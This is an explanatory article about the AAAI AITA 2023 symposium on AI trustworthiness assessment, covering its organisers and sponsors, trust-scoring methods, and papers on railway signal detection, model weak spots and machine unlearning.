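# AITA 2023: The AAAI Spring Symposium on AI Trustworthiness Assessment

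## What was AITA 2023, who ran it and what did it publish?

AITA 2023, short for AI Trustworthiness Assessment, was a scientific meeting on how to measure, test and certify whether an artificial intelligence system deserves trust. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers, held it on 27–29 March 2023 at the Hyatt Regency hotel at San Francisco Airport. Most of its 18 papers came from European companies and research institutes, and many concerned railway, driving or medical systems whose failure can injure people. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the papers in 2024.

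AAAI's spring symposia are small meetings that run in parallel at one site. AAAI says they usually have 40 to 75 participants each. They last two and a half days, which AAAI says leaves considerably more time for feedback and discussion than a one-day workshop and suits new communities in emerging fields. AITA was one of eight symposia in 2023, and each participant was to attend only one. According to Robophilosophy's blog post *AAAI 2023 Spring Symposia in San Fran*, Stanford University did not host the series that year because it lacked the staff.

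Another of the eight covered the evaluation and design of generalist systems, models no longer restricted to narrow tasks. AITA's papers are mostly about systems that do one job in a known setting, and none of their titles mentions a large language model.

### The problem in the call

The organisers started from critical systems, in fields such as avionics, mobility, healthcare and finance, whose makers must prove that the systems are trustworthy. In AAAI's *Call for Papers*, they describe the accuracy percentage alone as "a highly misleading metric". Suppose a camera system recognises 99 per cent of the railway signals in a test set. That figure is the same whether the misses are random or are all signals half covered by snow. The next video frame will usually correct random misses, but if the misses are all due to snow, the system may fail every winter morning.

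In a longer statement, AAAI's *Motivation*, the organisers add that conventional software testing methods fall short, and that test coverage, the share of a program that the tests have exercised, is difficult to measure even in principle. For hand-written code, an engineer can count the lines run and the branches taken. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test image can exercise nearly all of its code while the engineer still knows almost nothing about how the network behaves on other images.

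The organisers propose to "assess the trust and trustworthiness" of such systems, but they do not distinguish between the two terms. Trust is an attitude that people hold towards a system, while trustworthiness is the system's ability to meet its stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Drivers may trust a lane-keeping system that does not deserve it, and doctors may ignore a sound diagnostic tool because they do not trust it. Questionnaires and experiments with users can measure trust, but establishing trustworthiness requires tests, proofs or audits. A system that works well still fails the definition if its makers cannot show that it does.

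An attribute is one component of trustworthiness, such as robustness, explainability, fairness or data quality. AAAI lists fourteen and leaves the list open. Engineers know many of them as non-functional requirements, which specify how well a system should do its job rather than what the job is. Which attributes count, and what level of each is enough, depends on the field, the expected use, the people involved and how critical the application is. This partly conflicts with the organisers' wish for "objective attributes", because even if robustness can be measured objectively, deciding that it matters more than explainability in a braking system is a judgement that somebody has to make and defend. The organisers expect attributes to conflict with each other, and hope that clear specifications will expose these conflicts and prompt engineers to find designs that remove some of them.

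The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend a system to work and for which the assessor examines it. For the signal detector, these might be particular lines, a type of camera, a range of speeds and the permitted weather. The organisers treat validation, monitoring, assessing and auditing as different names for one basic task, making sure that the AI performs well inside this domain. A favourable result therefore doesn't show that the system works well outside it. A developer can also make a system look better than it will prove in use by defining the domain too narrowly.

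The organisers see assessment as starting with the first specification and continuing through sale, updates and maintenance. They list regulators, developers, customers, end users and reinsurance companies among those who carry it out, for different reasons. They doubt that technical measures will be enough, and expect full trustworthiness only where the organisations that develop and use AI have suitable rules and processes of their own. They want social scientists and humanities scholars to help turn ethical values into standards that an assessor can apply.

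The statement ends with eight questions. Some are technical, such as how to qualify a dataset for the system that engineers will train on it, or how to generate test examples for rare cases. Others are harder to define, such as how to evaluate accountability and controllability, if possible with numbers, and how a system's generality affects its trustworthiness.

### Organisers and sponsors

The symposium's chair was Bertrand Braunschweig, scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on reliable AI. The other six organisers were Stefan Buijsman (TU Delft), Faïcel Chamroukhi (SystemX, a French technology research institute), Fredrik Heintz (Linköping University), Foutse Khomh (Polytechnique Montréal and the Mila institute), Juliette Mattioli (the electronics and defence company Thales) and Maximilian Poretschkin (Fraunhofer IAIS, a German institute for applied AI research).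 All seven sat on the programme committee with twelve others, including Francesca Rossi of IBM, Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Thomas Waschulzik of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility.

AAAI's *Sponsors* describes the work of the symposium's four sponsors. Confiance.ai is the technological part of a French state initiative to make AI systems secure, reliable and certified. SystemX coordinates it. IRT Saint Exupéry's *1st Edition of Confiance.ai Forum* names its thirteen members, including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the car-parts maker Valeo. TAILOR was a European Union project that built a network of research centres to lay the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI, combining machine learning with optimisation and reasoning. IVADO, in Québec, brings researchers, companies and public institutions together around AI projects. In the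 German project Zertifizierte KI ("certified AI"), Fraunhofer IAIS, the Federal Office for Information Security and the standards institute DIN develop test procedures for certifying AI systems.

Two of the four sponsors had certification as an explicit aim, and both had people among the organisers. This may help explain why European regulation came up at a meeting in California. It took up little of the programme, with one paper on the European Union's AI Act and a short overview at the start of a talk by Poretschkin.

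### The programme

The organisers scheduled four keynotes, an invited talk, 15 paper talks in six technical sessions and three posters. According to AAAI's *Keynotes*, Freddy Lécué of the bank J.P. Morgan spoke on explainable AI in finance, Stefan Wrobel of Fraunhofer IAIS on the path from reliable algorithms to certified systems, and Christophe Labreuche of Thales on combining many measurements into one trust score. Poretschkin, the invited speaker, presented a catalogue for assessing AI systems. *Keynotes* gives no title or abstract for the fourth keynote speaker, Tabassi, who led NIST's programme on trustworthy and responsible AI.

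The papers fall under five themes, one of which took up two sessions, plus the posters:

| Theme | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness measures | 5 | Ratings for text-processing services; attributes and their indicators; weak spots of neural networks; decision-tree learning; explanations in teams of people and software agents |
| Performance indicators | 3 | Confidence in object detection; the quality of rules extracted from opaque models; weather monitoring and snow removal in camera images |
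| Risks and vulnerabilities | 2 | Fairness after a model "unlearns" some of its training data; watermarks that prove ownership of a model |
| Processes and governance | 3 | Ethical risk assessment; conformity assessment under the EU AI Act; safe development of railway software |
| Dataset qualification | 2 | Two interactive tools for checking data quality |
| Posters | 3 | Visual inspection of a medical model; railway signal detection with statistical guarantees; gender and job matching |

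The symposium covered the eight questions unevenly. Data, indicators, vulnerabilities and governance each had a session, but accountability, controllability and generality had none, and no title mentions them. This gap is perhaps not surprising, because the organisers had the fewest ready measures for those three questions.

AAAI's *Preliminary Program* also scheduled two round tables, of 45 minutes and an hour, and a half-hour closing discussion, but gave no topic for any of them. AAAI's site still marks this programme as preliminary. The papers, at least, probably went ahead as planned, since the organisers later listed the same 18 under the same themes.

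### Who wrote the papers

By the affiliations in AAAI's *Accepted Papers*, 14 of the 18 first authors worked in Europe:

| Country of first author | Papers |
|---|---|
| France | 5 |
| Germany | 5 |
| Italy | 2 |
| United States | 2 |
| Switzerland | 1 |
| Netherlands | 1 |
| Canada | 1 |
| Australia | 1 |

The papers came from several countries, but from a fairly small group of people and organisations. Mattioli, an organiser, was first author of the overview of attributes and key performance indicators (KPIs, the measurable quantities an assessor uses to judge how well a system meets an attribute). Waschulzik, of the programme committee, co-wrote three of the five German papers: the one on railway software and both papers on data-quality tools. The other two German papers came from Fraunhofer IAIS. All five French papers had at least one author from a member of Confiance.ai. One of the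 Italian papers, Sabbatini and Calegari's *On the Evaluation of the Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Black Boxes* (2024), has a link to TAILOR.

Such overlap is common in a young field, where the people able to organise a meeting are often the ones doing the research, and it does not count against any single result. But it does mean that the 18 papers are better read as reports on a few large programmes and the industrial problems they were working on than as a representative sample of research on trustworthy AI in 2023. Railways, for instance, are prominent because Siemens Mobility and the French railway company SNCF supplied authors.

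### From talks to articles

From 2019, AAAI left the proceedings to each symposium's organisers, and some published nothing, according to Robophilosophy's *AAAI Spring Symposia Return to their Roots* (2024). Speakers therefore could not count on a publication. AAAI resumed central publication in 2024, the year after AITA.

AITA's organisers published the papers as a special collection of the journal *AI and Ethics*, in volume 4, issue 1 (2024), under the slightly different name *AI Trustworthiness Evaluation*. The guest editors were Braunschweig, Mattioli and Eva Thelisson of the AI Transparency Institute in Lausanne. Mattioli and Thelisson each had a paper in the collection. Its 19 items are the preface and all 18 papers. Katarzyna Kapusta and colleagues' paper on watermarking is easy to overlook. It belongs between pages 93 and 105, directly after the paper on unlearning, in the order given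 in the organisers' preface.

At least five papers are open access: those on unlearning and fairness, the weak spots of neural networks, the two data-quality tools and the medical model. Four of these five come from Germany.

The first articles went online on 19 December 2023, almost nine months after the talks, and the one on snow removal followed in April 2024. Titles and author lists changed little. Bryan Lavender and colleagues shortened a long title to *Positive and negative explanation effects in human–agent teams*, and Alessio Tartaro and colleagues added "AI" to the start of *Risk assessment using ethical dimensions*. Himanshu Verma joined Thelisson, the sole author of the talk on conformity assessment, as co-author of the article. The authors also had time to revise their results, so the numbers in an article may differ from those presented in San Francisco.

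The discussions are much less well documented. The three-page preface, *AITA* (Braunschweig, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024), reprints the motivation, lists the papers and describes the sponsors, but gives no attendance figure or account of the round tables. Such an account is most likely to be in *AITA* (Mattioli and Braunschweig, 2023), a two-page report in *AI Magazine*. Without a record of the debate, it is hard to know whether the participants agreed on anything, such as which attributes an assessor should put first.

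No second AITA seems to have followed, but several people involved in it met again at a related event in AAAI's autumn series, *AI Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment for Challenged Contexts (ATRACC)*. ATRACC is a separate series founded by Brian Jalaian, according to his 2024 announcement of the same title. Mattioli, Poretschkin and André Meyer-Vitali, all from AITA's committee, served on ATRACC's committee in 2025. Braunschweig co-chaired that year's meeting, which drew 38 participants and accepted 24 papers, according to *Reports of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 Fall Symposium Series* (Braunschweig, Cornell and colleagues). Buijsman gave a keynote there, as did Biplav Srivastava, first author of AITA's paper on text-processing services. One talk dealt with the insurance industry, which AITA's organisers had listed among those with a reason to assess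 AI. Braunschweig and colleagues report that insurers were not yet prepared for the risks of complex AI systems.

AAAI scheduled the third ATRACC for 5–7 November 2026. The call, AAAI's *The 3rd Symposium on AI Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment for Challenged Contexts*, still lists operational design domains and conformity assessment as topics. It also lists subjects absent from AITA's titles three years earlier, including teams of AI agents, the misuse of tools by such agents, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads.

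## Can trustworthiness and explainability be scored?

Scoring an AI system's trustworthiness requires a list of attributes, a way to measure each one and a rule for combining the results. Juliette Mattioli and seven co-authors worked on this for the Confiance.ai programme. In their AITA paper, *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs* (2024), they use surveys of quality measures to look for the attributes that matter in safety-critical machine learning, with a KPI or another assessment method for each. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier et al., 2023), which the same eight people wrote for the AAAI workshop SafeAI, explains how to combine the measurements.

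### Attributes and their indicators

Mattioli and colleagues arrange the attributes in a tree, with the overall evaluation at the root and things an assessor can measure or check at the leaves. In between are four groups: technology (such as accuracy, robustness and security), interaction (such as usability and explainability), ethics (such as fairness and privacy) and trust intermediaries, meaning audit and certification. Explainability could go under either ethics or interaction, and they admit that the programme's choice was arbitrary. The choice can still affect a score. If an assessor gives each group the same weight and splits that weight equally among the group's attributes, an attribute counts for more in a smaller group.

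The groups also vary from paper to paper. Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues (2022) sorted attributes by engineering discipline. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2024) lists six broad attributes: data and knowledge quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* uses five groups: systems engineering, security, safety, AI development and model engineering. It has no separate group for ethics. Some variation is natural because an army and a hospital expect different things, but as a result two trust scores may not cover the same attributes.

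Data quality has the most indicators. For completeness, Mattioli and colleagues take the share of entries that are not missing. For timeliness they use

timeliness = (1 − age / shelf life)^s

where the shelf life is how long a value stays up to date, and s sets how steeply the score falls as the value ages. A reading three months old with a shelf life of twelve months scores 0.75 if s is 1, and 0.56 if s is 2. Experts choose both the shelf life and s, so the result depends partly on their opinion. For correctness the authors use 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the recorded value and the true one. Here even the unit matters: a position that is wrong by half a kilometre scores 0.67 if the assessor measures in kilometres and 0.002 if she measures in metres.

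Robustness is easier to define than to verify. A model is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input within a chosen distance, for instance every image whose pixels differ only slightly. Global robustness extends this to the whole set of inputs and may be infeasible to verify. Any test of robustness also needs a clear operational design domain. Awadid and colleagues complain that many AI prototypes have none, or only a vague one that amounts to whatever the training data covered.

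Explainability is the hardest attribute to measure. Mattioli and colleagues find no agreed method or scale for it, and they expect that people will have to judge the quality of explanations. They also accept that nobody can measure trustworthiness as a whole in the strict sense, which means comparing a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, as a ruler does for length. Instead, they place each attribute on a scale of numbers, ranks or categories.

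### Combining the measurements

The authors combine the results by multi-criteria decision aiding (MCDA), a family of methods for turning several measurements into one judgement in line with stated preferences. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Arrange the relevant attributes in a tree.
2. Choose a KPI or another form of evaluation for each leaf.
3. Convert every result to a scale from 0, where the property is absent, to 1, where the system fully satisfies the criterion.
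4. Combine the converted results into scores for the higher levels of the tree.

The third step converts measurements to a scale that expresses how satisfied the stakeholders are. An accuracy of 95 per cent might score 0.95 for the makers of a film recommender and almost zero for the makers of an automatic brake. The authors recommend building these conversions with MACBETH, in which people describe in words how much better one level is than another and an analyst derives numbers from their answers.

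For the fourth step the assessor needs an aggregation function. The authors require it to give 0 when every result is 0 and 1 when every result is 1, and never to fall when a result improves. Many functions meet these conditions, and they can rank the same systems differently. The following figures are an invented illustration, with weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for robustness and explainability:

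| System | Accuracy | Robustness | Explainability | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A scores higher on the average and B scores higher on the minimum, because the average lets high accuracy make up for poor robustness, while the minimum depends only on the weakest attribute. Neither calculation is wrong, and measuring A and B further would not settle which to use. That choice is a value judgement about whether strength in one respect may excuse weakness in another. The weights are also a value judgement. If the stakeholders move 0.1 of the weight from accuracy to robustness, B wins on the average too, by 0.775 to 0.755.

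A weighted average also assumes that the attributes are independent, which Mattioli and colleagues call a major limitation. They suggest the Choquet integral, which assigns weights to combinations of attributes as well as to single ones. In the example, A scores at least 0.40 on all three attributes, at least 0.80 on accuracy and explainability, and 0.95 on accuracy. The Choquet integral counts the first 0.40 in full, multiplies the next 0.40 by the weight of accuracy and explainability together, and multiplies the last 0.15 by the weight of accuracy. If the pair's weight is the sum of the two attributes' weights, 0.8, the result is 0.81, the same as the weighted average. If the stakeholders decide that good explanations add nothing to an accurate system that is not robust, the pair's weight drops to 0.6 and A's score to 0.73, while B's score stays at 0.78.

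This flexibility requires stakeholders to set more weights, six for three attributes and 1,022 for ten. The 2023 paper describes the aggregation step as work in progress and gives no combined score for a real system.

Christophe Labreuche of Thales took up the subject in his keynote. According to the abstract on AAAI's site, he saw two uses for a trust score: choosing an AI system before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. He pointed out that such a score is itself an AI function, so its own trustworthiness needs checking. He proposed four questions:

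- How can one guarantee anything about the score's output?
- What kind of training data can the method handle?
- How can one explain the score?
- How should it deal with uncertain inputs?

The last question matters even in the small example above. If A's robustness measurement could be wrong by 0.15, A's average could be as low as 0.78, the same as B's. A ranking without a margin of error would not show that the two might be tied.

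### Rating services from outside

Mattioli's method requires an assessor to know a lot about the data and the model, but a company that buys a translation service online usually has access to neither. *Advances in Automatically Rating the Trustworthiness of Text Processing Services* (Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2023) proposes that independent raters send chosen inputs to such a service, analyse the outputs statistically and publish a label. The idea comes from nutrition labels on packaged food, although in the United States manufacturers apply those labels themselves under the regulator's rules.

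Their most developed example is a test of translators for gender bias. The rater takes pairs of sentences such as "She is a florist. He is a gardener", has the service translate them into another language and back into English, and compares the pronouns. Turkish, for instance, has a single word for "he" and "she", so a service translating back from it has to pick one. The rating has two stages:

- The rater first sends input that is balanced between the genders. If the output is unbalanced, the service gets the worst label, "biased".
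- If the service passes, the rater sends unbalanced input. A service that reproduces the imbalance is "data-sensitive", and one that evens it out gets the best label, "unbiased compensated".

The top rating may conflict with accuracy, because it goes to a service that corrects gender imbalance in its input. If both input sentences are about men, a faithful translation should be about men too. The test also checks only gender, so a poor translator could do well.

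Services often feed into each other, and Srivastava and colleagues give a table for rating a chain of two. In most cases the chain takes the label of the second service. But a biased service followed by a data-sensitive one makes a biased chain, because the second passes the bias on. Two biased services in a row can produce any of the three labels, so the rater has to test the chain itself.

The chatbot ratings cover four issues: bias, abusive language, information leaks and conversation complexity. User profiles set how much each issue counts, so a chatbot can get a different rating for people who care most about privacy. The label records whether the chatbot's behaviour stays the same or changes with the model, the training data or its users.

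They also outline a more general test based on cause and effect, using the example of sentiment analysis systems, which score how positive or negative a text is. The rater varies the name or pronoun in sentences such as "Amanda is angry" and checks whether the score changes with gender or race. Only the emotion word should affect the score. If the test sentences pair certain groups with certain emotions more often, the rater has to correct for that before comparing the results. The rating is low, medium or high depending on the size of the remaining difference.

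The paper mainly summarises earlier studies. It reports significant gender differences in all the translation tests it reviews, and a user study in which people found the bias ratings useful. It also cites a 2018 test in which up to 75 per cent of sentiment systems changed their scores depending on the gender or race of the person mentioned. This is decent evidence that outside testing can detect a specific fault, but weaker evidence for a general trust label, since the paper says that its labels for translators and chatbots do not carry over to other systems.

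### Scoring rules extracted from a model

One way to explain an opaque model is to extract a set of if-then rules that imitate it. Different methods extract different rules, so a user needs some way to compare them. In their AITA paper, Federico Sabbatini and Roberta Calegari proposed a single score for this purpose. They restate the formula in a later paper (Sabbatini and Calegari, in *Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Evaluation Metrics*, 2023):

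score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 − coverage) × number of rules

Coverage is the share of possible inputs for which the rules give an answer, and a lower score is better. The authors tested several extraction methods on a model that sorts iris flowers into three species. The model itself was 97 per cent accurate. Four of the results were:

| Extraction method | Accuracy | Coverage | Rules | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
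| CReEPy (two features) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.09 |
| GridEx (three rules) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.13 |
| CART | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.15 |
| GridEx (six rules) | 0.98 | 0.43 | 6 | 0.19 |

The order looks sensible here, but the formula works poorly at the extremes. It subtracts coverage from 2 rather than 1 because otherwise full coverage would make the whole score zero, whatever the other values. The accuracy term has no similar safeguard, so a single rule that is always right but applies to only a tiny part of the possible inputs gets a perfect score of 0. A year earlier, Sabbatini and Calegari (2022) had called such a rule useless in *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes*. They later argued that an error of zero practically never occurs, which is fair for a whole data set but less so for a small part of one.

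Readability is the harder problem, because the score reduces it to the number of rules. The 2022 paper explains why more detailed counting doesn't help much. "Colour is blue or colour is red" mentions the variable twice and "colour is in {blue, red}" mentions it once, yet both take the same effort to apply. Some rules require a number of conditions out of a longer list. Most people would find one-of-five easier than three-of-five, but it is unclear whether five-of-nine is easier than four-of-ten. Order also matters, because the fourth rule in an ordered list applies only if the first three do not, so the reader has to keep those in mind too.

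### Explanations and the people who use them

Sabbatini and Calegari's formula doesn't take into account how well anyone understands the rules. Bryan Lavender, Sami Abuhaimed and Sandip Sen gave a talk that, judging by its title on AAAI's site, compared how positive and negative explanations affect people's satisfaction and performance when they work in teams with software agents. An explanation that pleases people may not help them do the task, so even a direct test on users won't necessarily produce a single score for how good an explanation is.

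Freddy Lécué's keynote covered finance, where explanations have immediate consequences. In his abstract on AAAI's site, he argues that financial institutions need to understand the reasons behind a model's predictions, especially in loan underwriting and risk management. He planned to review recent progress and the areas where explanation techniques had to improve, including large language models. A short list of rules might convince a bank's risk team that a lending model is sound, but a rejected applicant wants to know which facts about her led to the decision. The number of rules is a poor measure of whether she can learn that from the explanation.

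### One score or several?

Sabbatini and Calegari argue for a single score on practical grounds. They worry that when no set of rules is best on accuracy, coverage and readability together, personal bias will decide how people weigh a small gain in accuracy against a small loss in readability. Software that tunes an extraction method automatically also needs one number to optimise.

The main objection is that the qualities have no common unit. Mattioli and colleagues raise it themselves, comparing the task to combining "oranges and apples". They reply that MCDA first converts each result into a degree of satisfaction, and that these degrees can be compared. This answers the objection, but the resulting score measures how well a system suits the people whose preferences went into the calculation, not how trustworthy it is in general. Two companies could measure the same system identically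 and give it different scores, and both could be right. Mattioli and colleagues also suggest a radar chart, which shows every attribute on its own axis. The chart would make A's poor robustness easy to see, but it cannot show how attributes affect each other.

Sabbatini and Calegari's later paper, *ICE* (2025), supports the view that preferences are unavoidable. It compares four rules that are 95 per cent accurate with one rule that is 75 per cent accurate, both with full coverage. The four rules always do better on the earlier AITA score, by 0.20 to 0.25, even for a user who cares mostly about simplicity. In the new score, users set separate weights for accuracy and readability, and higher is better. With a weight of 0.5 for accuracy and 2 for readability, the single rule wins by about 0.98 to 0.92. With the weights reversed, the four rules win by about the same margin.

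The two scores can also rank methods differently when the user favours neither quality. On a data set of wines, the AITA score rated the four rules from a method called CREAM clearly above the three from CART, while the new score with equal weights put CART just ahead, by 0.972 to 0.970. Sabbatini and Calegari wanted a formula partly to keep personal judgement out of the comparison. But choosing the weights requires such judgement, and they acknowledge that they do not yet have a sound way to do it.

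## What did the papers find when they tested models and data?

Most of the AITA papers were about obtaining the measurements that a trust score depends on. The experiments were fairly small, and two of the main ones left out cases where a model misses an object altogether, the failures that matter most in a critical system.

### Railway signals and conformal prediction

High-speed lines already show signals inside the driver's cab. Extending this to the whole network would cost too much, so drivers on secondary lines still have to spot lights beside the track. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) worked on a detector that could help these drivers by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each signal it finds. They wanted to enlarge the boxes just enough to contain the whole signal in 90 per cent of cases.

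The railway study used conformal prediction, a statistical method that widens a model's predictions so that they contain the true answer with a chosen probability. Developers can apply it to any model without retraining the model or knowing how it works inside. The basic method for bounding boxes comes from *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees*, a 2022 paper on detecting pedestrians whose first author, Florence de Grancey, also worked on the railway study.

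The team took 1,395 images from 25 videos of French railway lines and marked 2,382 signals by hand. They used 300 images to choose a detector, 700 to calibrate it and 395 to test it. The best detector, DiffusionDet, usually found roughly where a signal was but rarely its exact outline. It scored 0.84 out of 1 when its box had to overlap the true one loosely, and 0.33 when the overlap had to be close.

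Calibration then took four steps:

1. Pair each box from the detector with the hand-drawn box that it overlaps.
2. For each of the four sides, measure how far the true edge lies outside the detector's box.
3. Sort the errors for each side and choose a value near the top as the margin for that side.
4. Add the four margins to every new box.

The choice in the third step needs a correction, because a box fails if any side falls short. The team therefore allowed each side to fail in only 2.5 per cent of cases, so that the failures add up to at most 10 per cent even if they never coincide. If the detector had found 999 signals in the calibration images, for example, the left margin would be the 975th smallest of the errors on the left.

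Before calibration, only 10.6 per cent of the boxes around detected signals contained the whole signal. Additive margins, which add a fixed number of pixels to each side, raised this to 92.1 per cent. Multiplicative margins, which grow with the size of the box, raised it to 89.4 per cent. This is slightly below the 90 per cent target but does not contradict the theory, under which the guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions of the procedure.

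The multiplicative margins make the box much larger. They were 0.22 of the width on the left, 0.21 of the width on the right, 0.37 of the height at the top and 0.21 of the height at the bottom. A box 20 pixels wide and 40 high grows to 28.6 by 63.2 pixels, about 2.26 times the original area. Any software that then reads the colour of the light has to search all of that area, which could include part of another signal.

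The 90 per cent is an average, so it can hide poor performance in some conditions, as can the accuracy percentage that AITA's organisers criticised. If nine tenths of the signals appear in daylight and the enlarged boxes contain 95 per cent of those, the system meets the target even if the boxes contain only 45 per cent of the signals at night.

The guarantee does not apply to signals that the detector misses, because without a box there is no error to measure and nothing to enlarge. If the detector finds 80 out of 100 signals and the margins work for 90 per cent of those, only 72 end up fully inside a box. The dataset may also contain too few missed signals, because the team selected video frames by running a detector with a low threshold, and frames in which it found nothing never reached the people who marked the signals. Andéol and colleagues describe conformal prediction as a complement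 to careful training rather than a substitute for it.

The guarantee also does not carry over directly to video. It requires exchangeable images, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Successive video frames are not exchangeable. If leaves cover the edge of a signal in one frame, they will probably cover it in the next, so failures come in runs. The team left at least three seconds between images to reduce this dependence, but a camera on a train films continuously. The success rate on separate images therefore does not show how often the system would fail over a train's whole approach to a signal.

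Later the same year, the team published a larger study, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), using 3,414 images from 41 videos. They added a guarantee on the share of a signal's pixels that the boxes contain. This is less strict than the original test, which counts a box as a complete failure if it cuts off a single row of pixels. They also introduced new ways of calculating the margins, which they say perform better. But the guarantee for individual boxes still applies only to signals that the detector finds, and the method still assumes exchangeable images.

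Bad weather can make the images a system receives in use differ from those used to calibrate it. In *Real-time Weather Monitoring and Desnowification through Image Purification*, Eliott Py and colleagues found that a program for removing snow from images worked better at some snow intensities than at others. Adding a small snow detector improved performance at counting gas cylinders by 40 per cent.

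An assessor may also want to know which individual detections are doubtful. In the *AI Trustworthiness Evaluation* collection, Christophe Gouguenheim and Ahmad Berjaoui propose neighbourhood sampling, which estimates confidence from the detector's behaviour on slightly altered versions of an image. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to monitor detectors in service, where correct labels are rarely available, by measuring how well the boxes from altered copies of the same image overlap. Consistency is only a rough guide to accuracy, because a detector that makes the same mistake on every copy would still get a good score.

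### Finding the real cause of a weak spot

*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) offers a method that needs little computation for checking whether a model does badly on one kind of input because of the feature that defines it or because of something else. For example, a classifier might do badly on one breed of dog because of the breed itself or because most photographs of that breed came from a different camera.

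They trained a neural network to label every pixel of a street scene, using 7,394 images from the driving simulator CARLA. The simulator picks its pedestrians from a stock of numbered digital figures and records facts about each one. For each of the 24,424 pedestrians in the analysis, they divided the area where the network's outline and the true outline overlap by the total area the two cover, so a perfect outline scores 1.

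Two figures, 9 and 23, had the lowest average scores. To find out why, the authors compared each with the four best figures. They matched each pedestrian in the smaller group with the most similar one in the other group, based on distance from the car, visibility, number of pixels, size and horizontal position, and dropped pairs that were not similar enough. If the gap in scores disappears among the matched pairs, the figure itself is probably not the cause.

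| Better figure | Gap to figure 9, before matching | After matching | Gap to figure 23, before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

The gap mostly disappears for figure 9, although about a third of it remains in the comparison with figure 8. Figure 9's pedestrians seem to have appeared in harder situations, for instance further away or partly hidden. The gap grows a little for figure 23.

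A developer deciding what data to collect would probably waste money on more images of figure 9, since the network handles it in ordinary situations. It would make more sense to find out what the difficult situations have in common. Matching helps with this too. The figure 9 pedestrians that resembled those of figure 8 scored 0.51 on average and the rest scored 0.39, so the developer can start with the lower-scoring group.

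More images of figure 23 might help, as it had only about half as many examples as figure 26, but Gannamaneni and colleagues did not test this by adding images and retraining the network. The number of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because figure 8 did well with far fewer examples than figure 9.

The method can rule out only recorded causes. If figure 23 wore dark clothes and often stood in front of dark walls, the five attributes would not show it, and matching would wrongly identify the figure as a whole as the cause. The paper acknowledges this limit. It is more serious for real photographs, which rarely come with the detailed descriptions a simulator provides.

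The authors also tested the network on its training images and excluded every pedestrian it had missed completely. A figure that the network often overlooks could therefore seem easier to detect than it is.

### Does deleting data make a model less fair?

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people the right to have their personal data deleted. But a model trained on a record may still reflect it after the record is deleted from the database. The safest solution is to retrain the model without the record, but this takes a lot of computation if requests keep coming. Machine unlearning methods try to get the same result with less computation.

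Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, compared two such methods with full retraining:

- **SISA** divides the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. After a deletion request, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained the deleted records.
- **AmnesiacML** stores the changes that each batch of training data makes to the model, and later subtracts those from the batches that contained the deleted records. It is fast, but it does not guarantee that every trace disappears.

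The tests used three datasets: 48,842 census records for predicting income, 45,211 bank records for predicting whether a customer will take out a savings deposit, and 7,215 criminal records for predicting reoffending. They examined fairness by sex and race in the census and criminal data, and by age in the bank data.

One of their four fairness measures was disparate impact, the rate of favourable predictions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. If a model predicts a high income for 20 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio is 0.5.

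Deleting between 1 and 20 per cent of the records at random had no clear effect on fairness with any method, as expected, since random deletion leaves the mix of people much the same. Real requests may be less random, for example if wealthy or highly educated people are more likely to make them. A second test therefore deleted half of the records of either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group. Five combinations of dataset and attribute gave ten cases, and SISA with a sharding strategy came closest to equal rates in nine of them.

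That strategy places the records most likely to be deleted in the same shards. In the experiment, the researchers knew in advance which group would ask for deletion. A company would have to predict this, and might then have to sort its customers by sex or race, which could be legally awkward. Even before any deletion, SISA was also up to 10 per cent less accurate than ordinary training on the two larger datasets.

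All the models were small neural networks with a single hidden layer, so the results are weak evidence about large models, which are the most expensive to retrain and for which unlearning would be most useful. Zhang and colleagues also do not explain why the methods affect fairness differently.

Later work casts some doubt on SISA's advantage. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites the AITA study as evidence that unlearning can increase disparities, and a 2023 study by Koch and Soll as showing that SISA and fairness are incompatible. It also explains why many other unlearning methods do not combine well with training for fairness. Those methods assume that each record contributes separately to the quantity that training minimises, but a fairness penalty compares people in different groups, so removing one person changes many comparisons.

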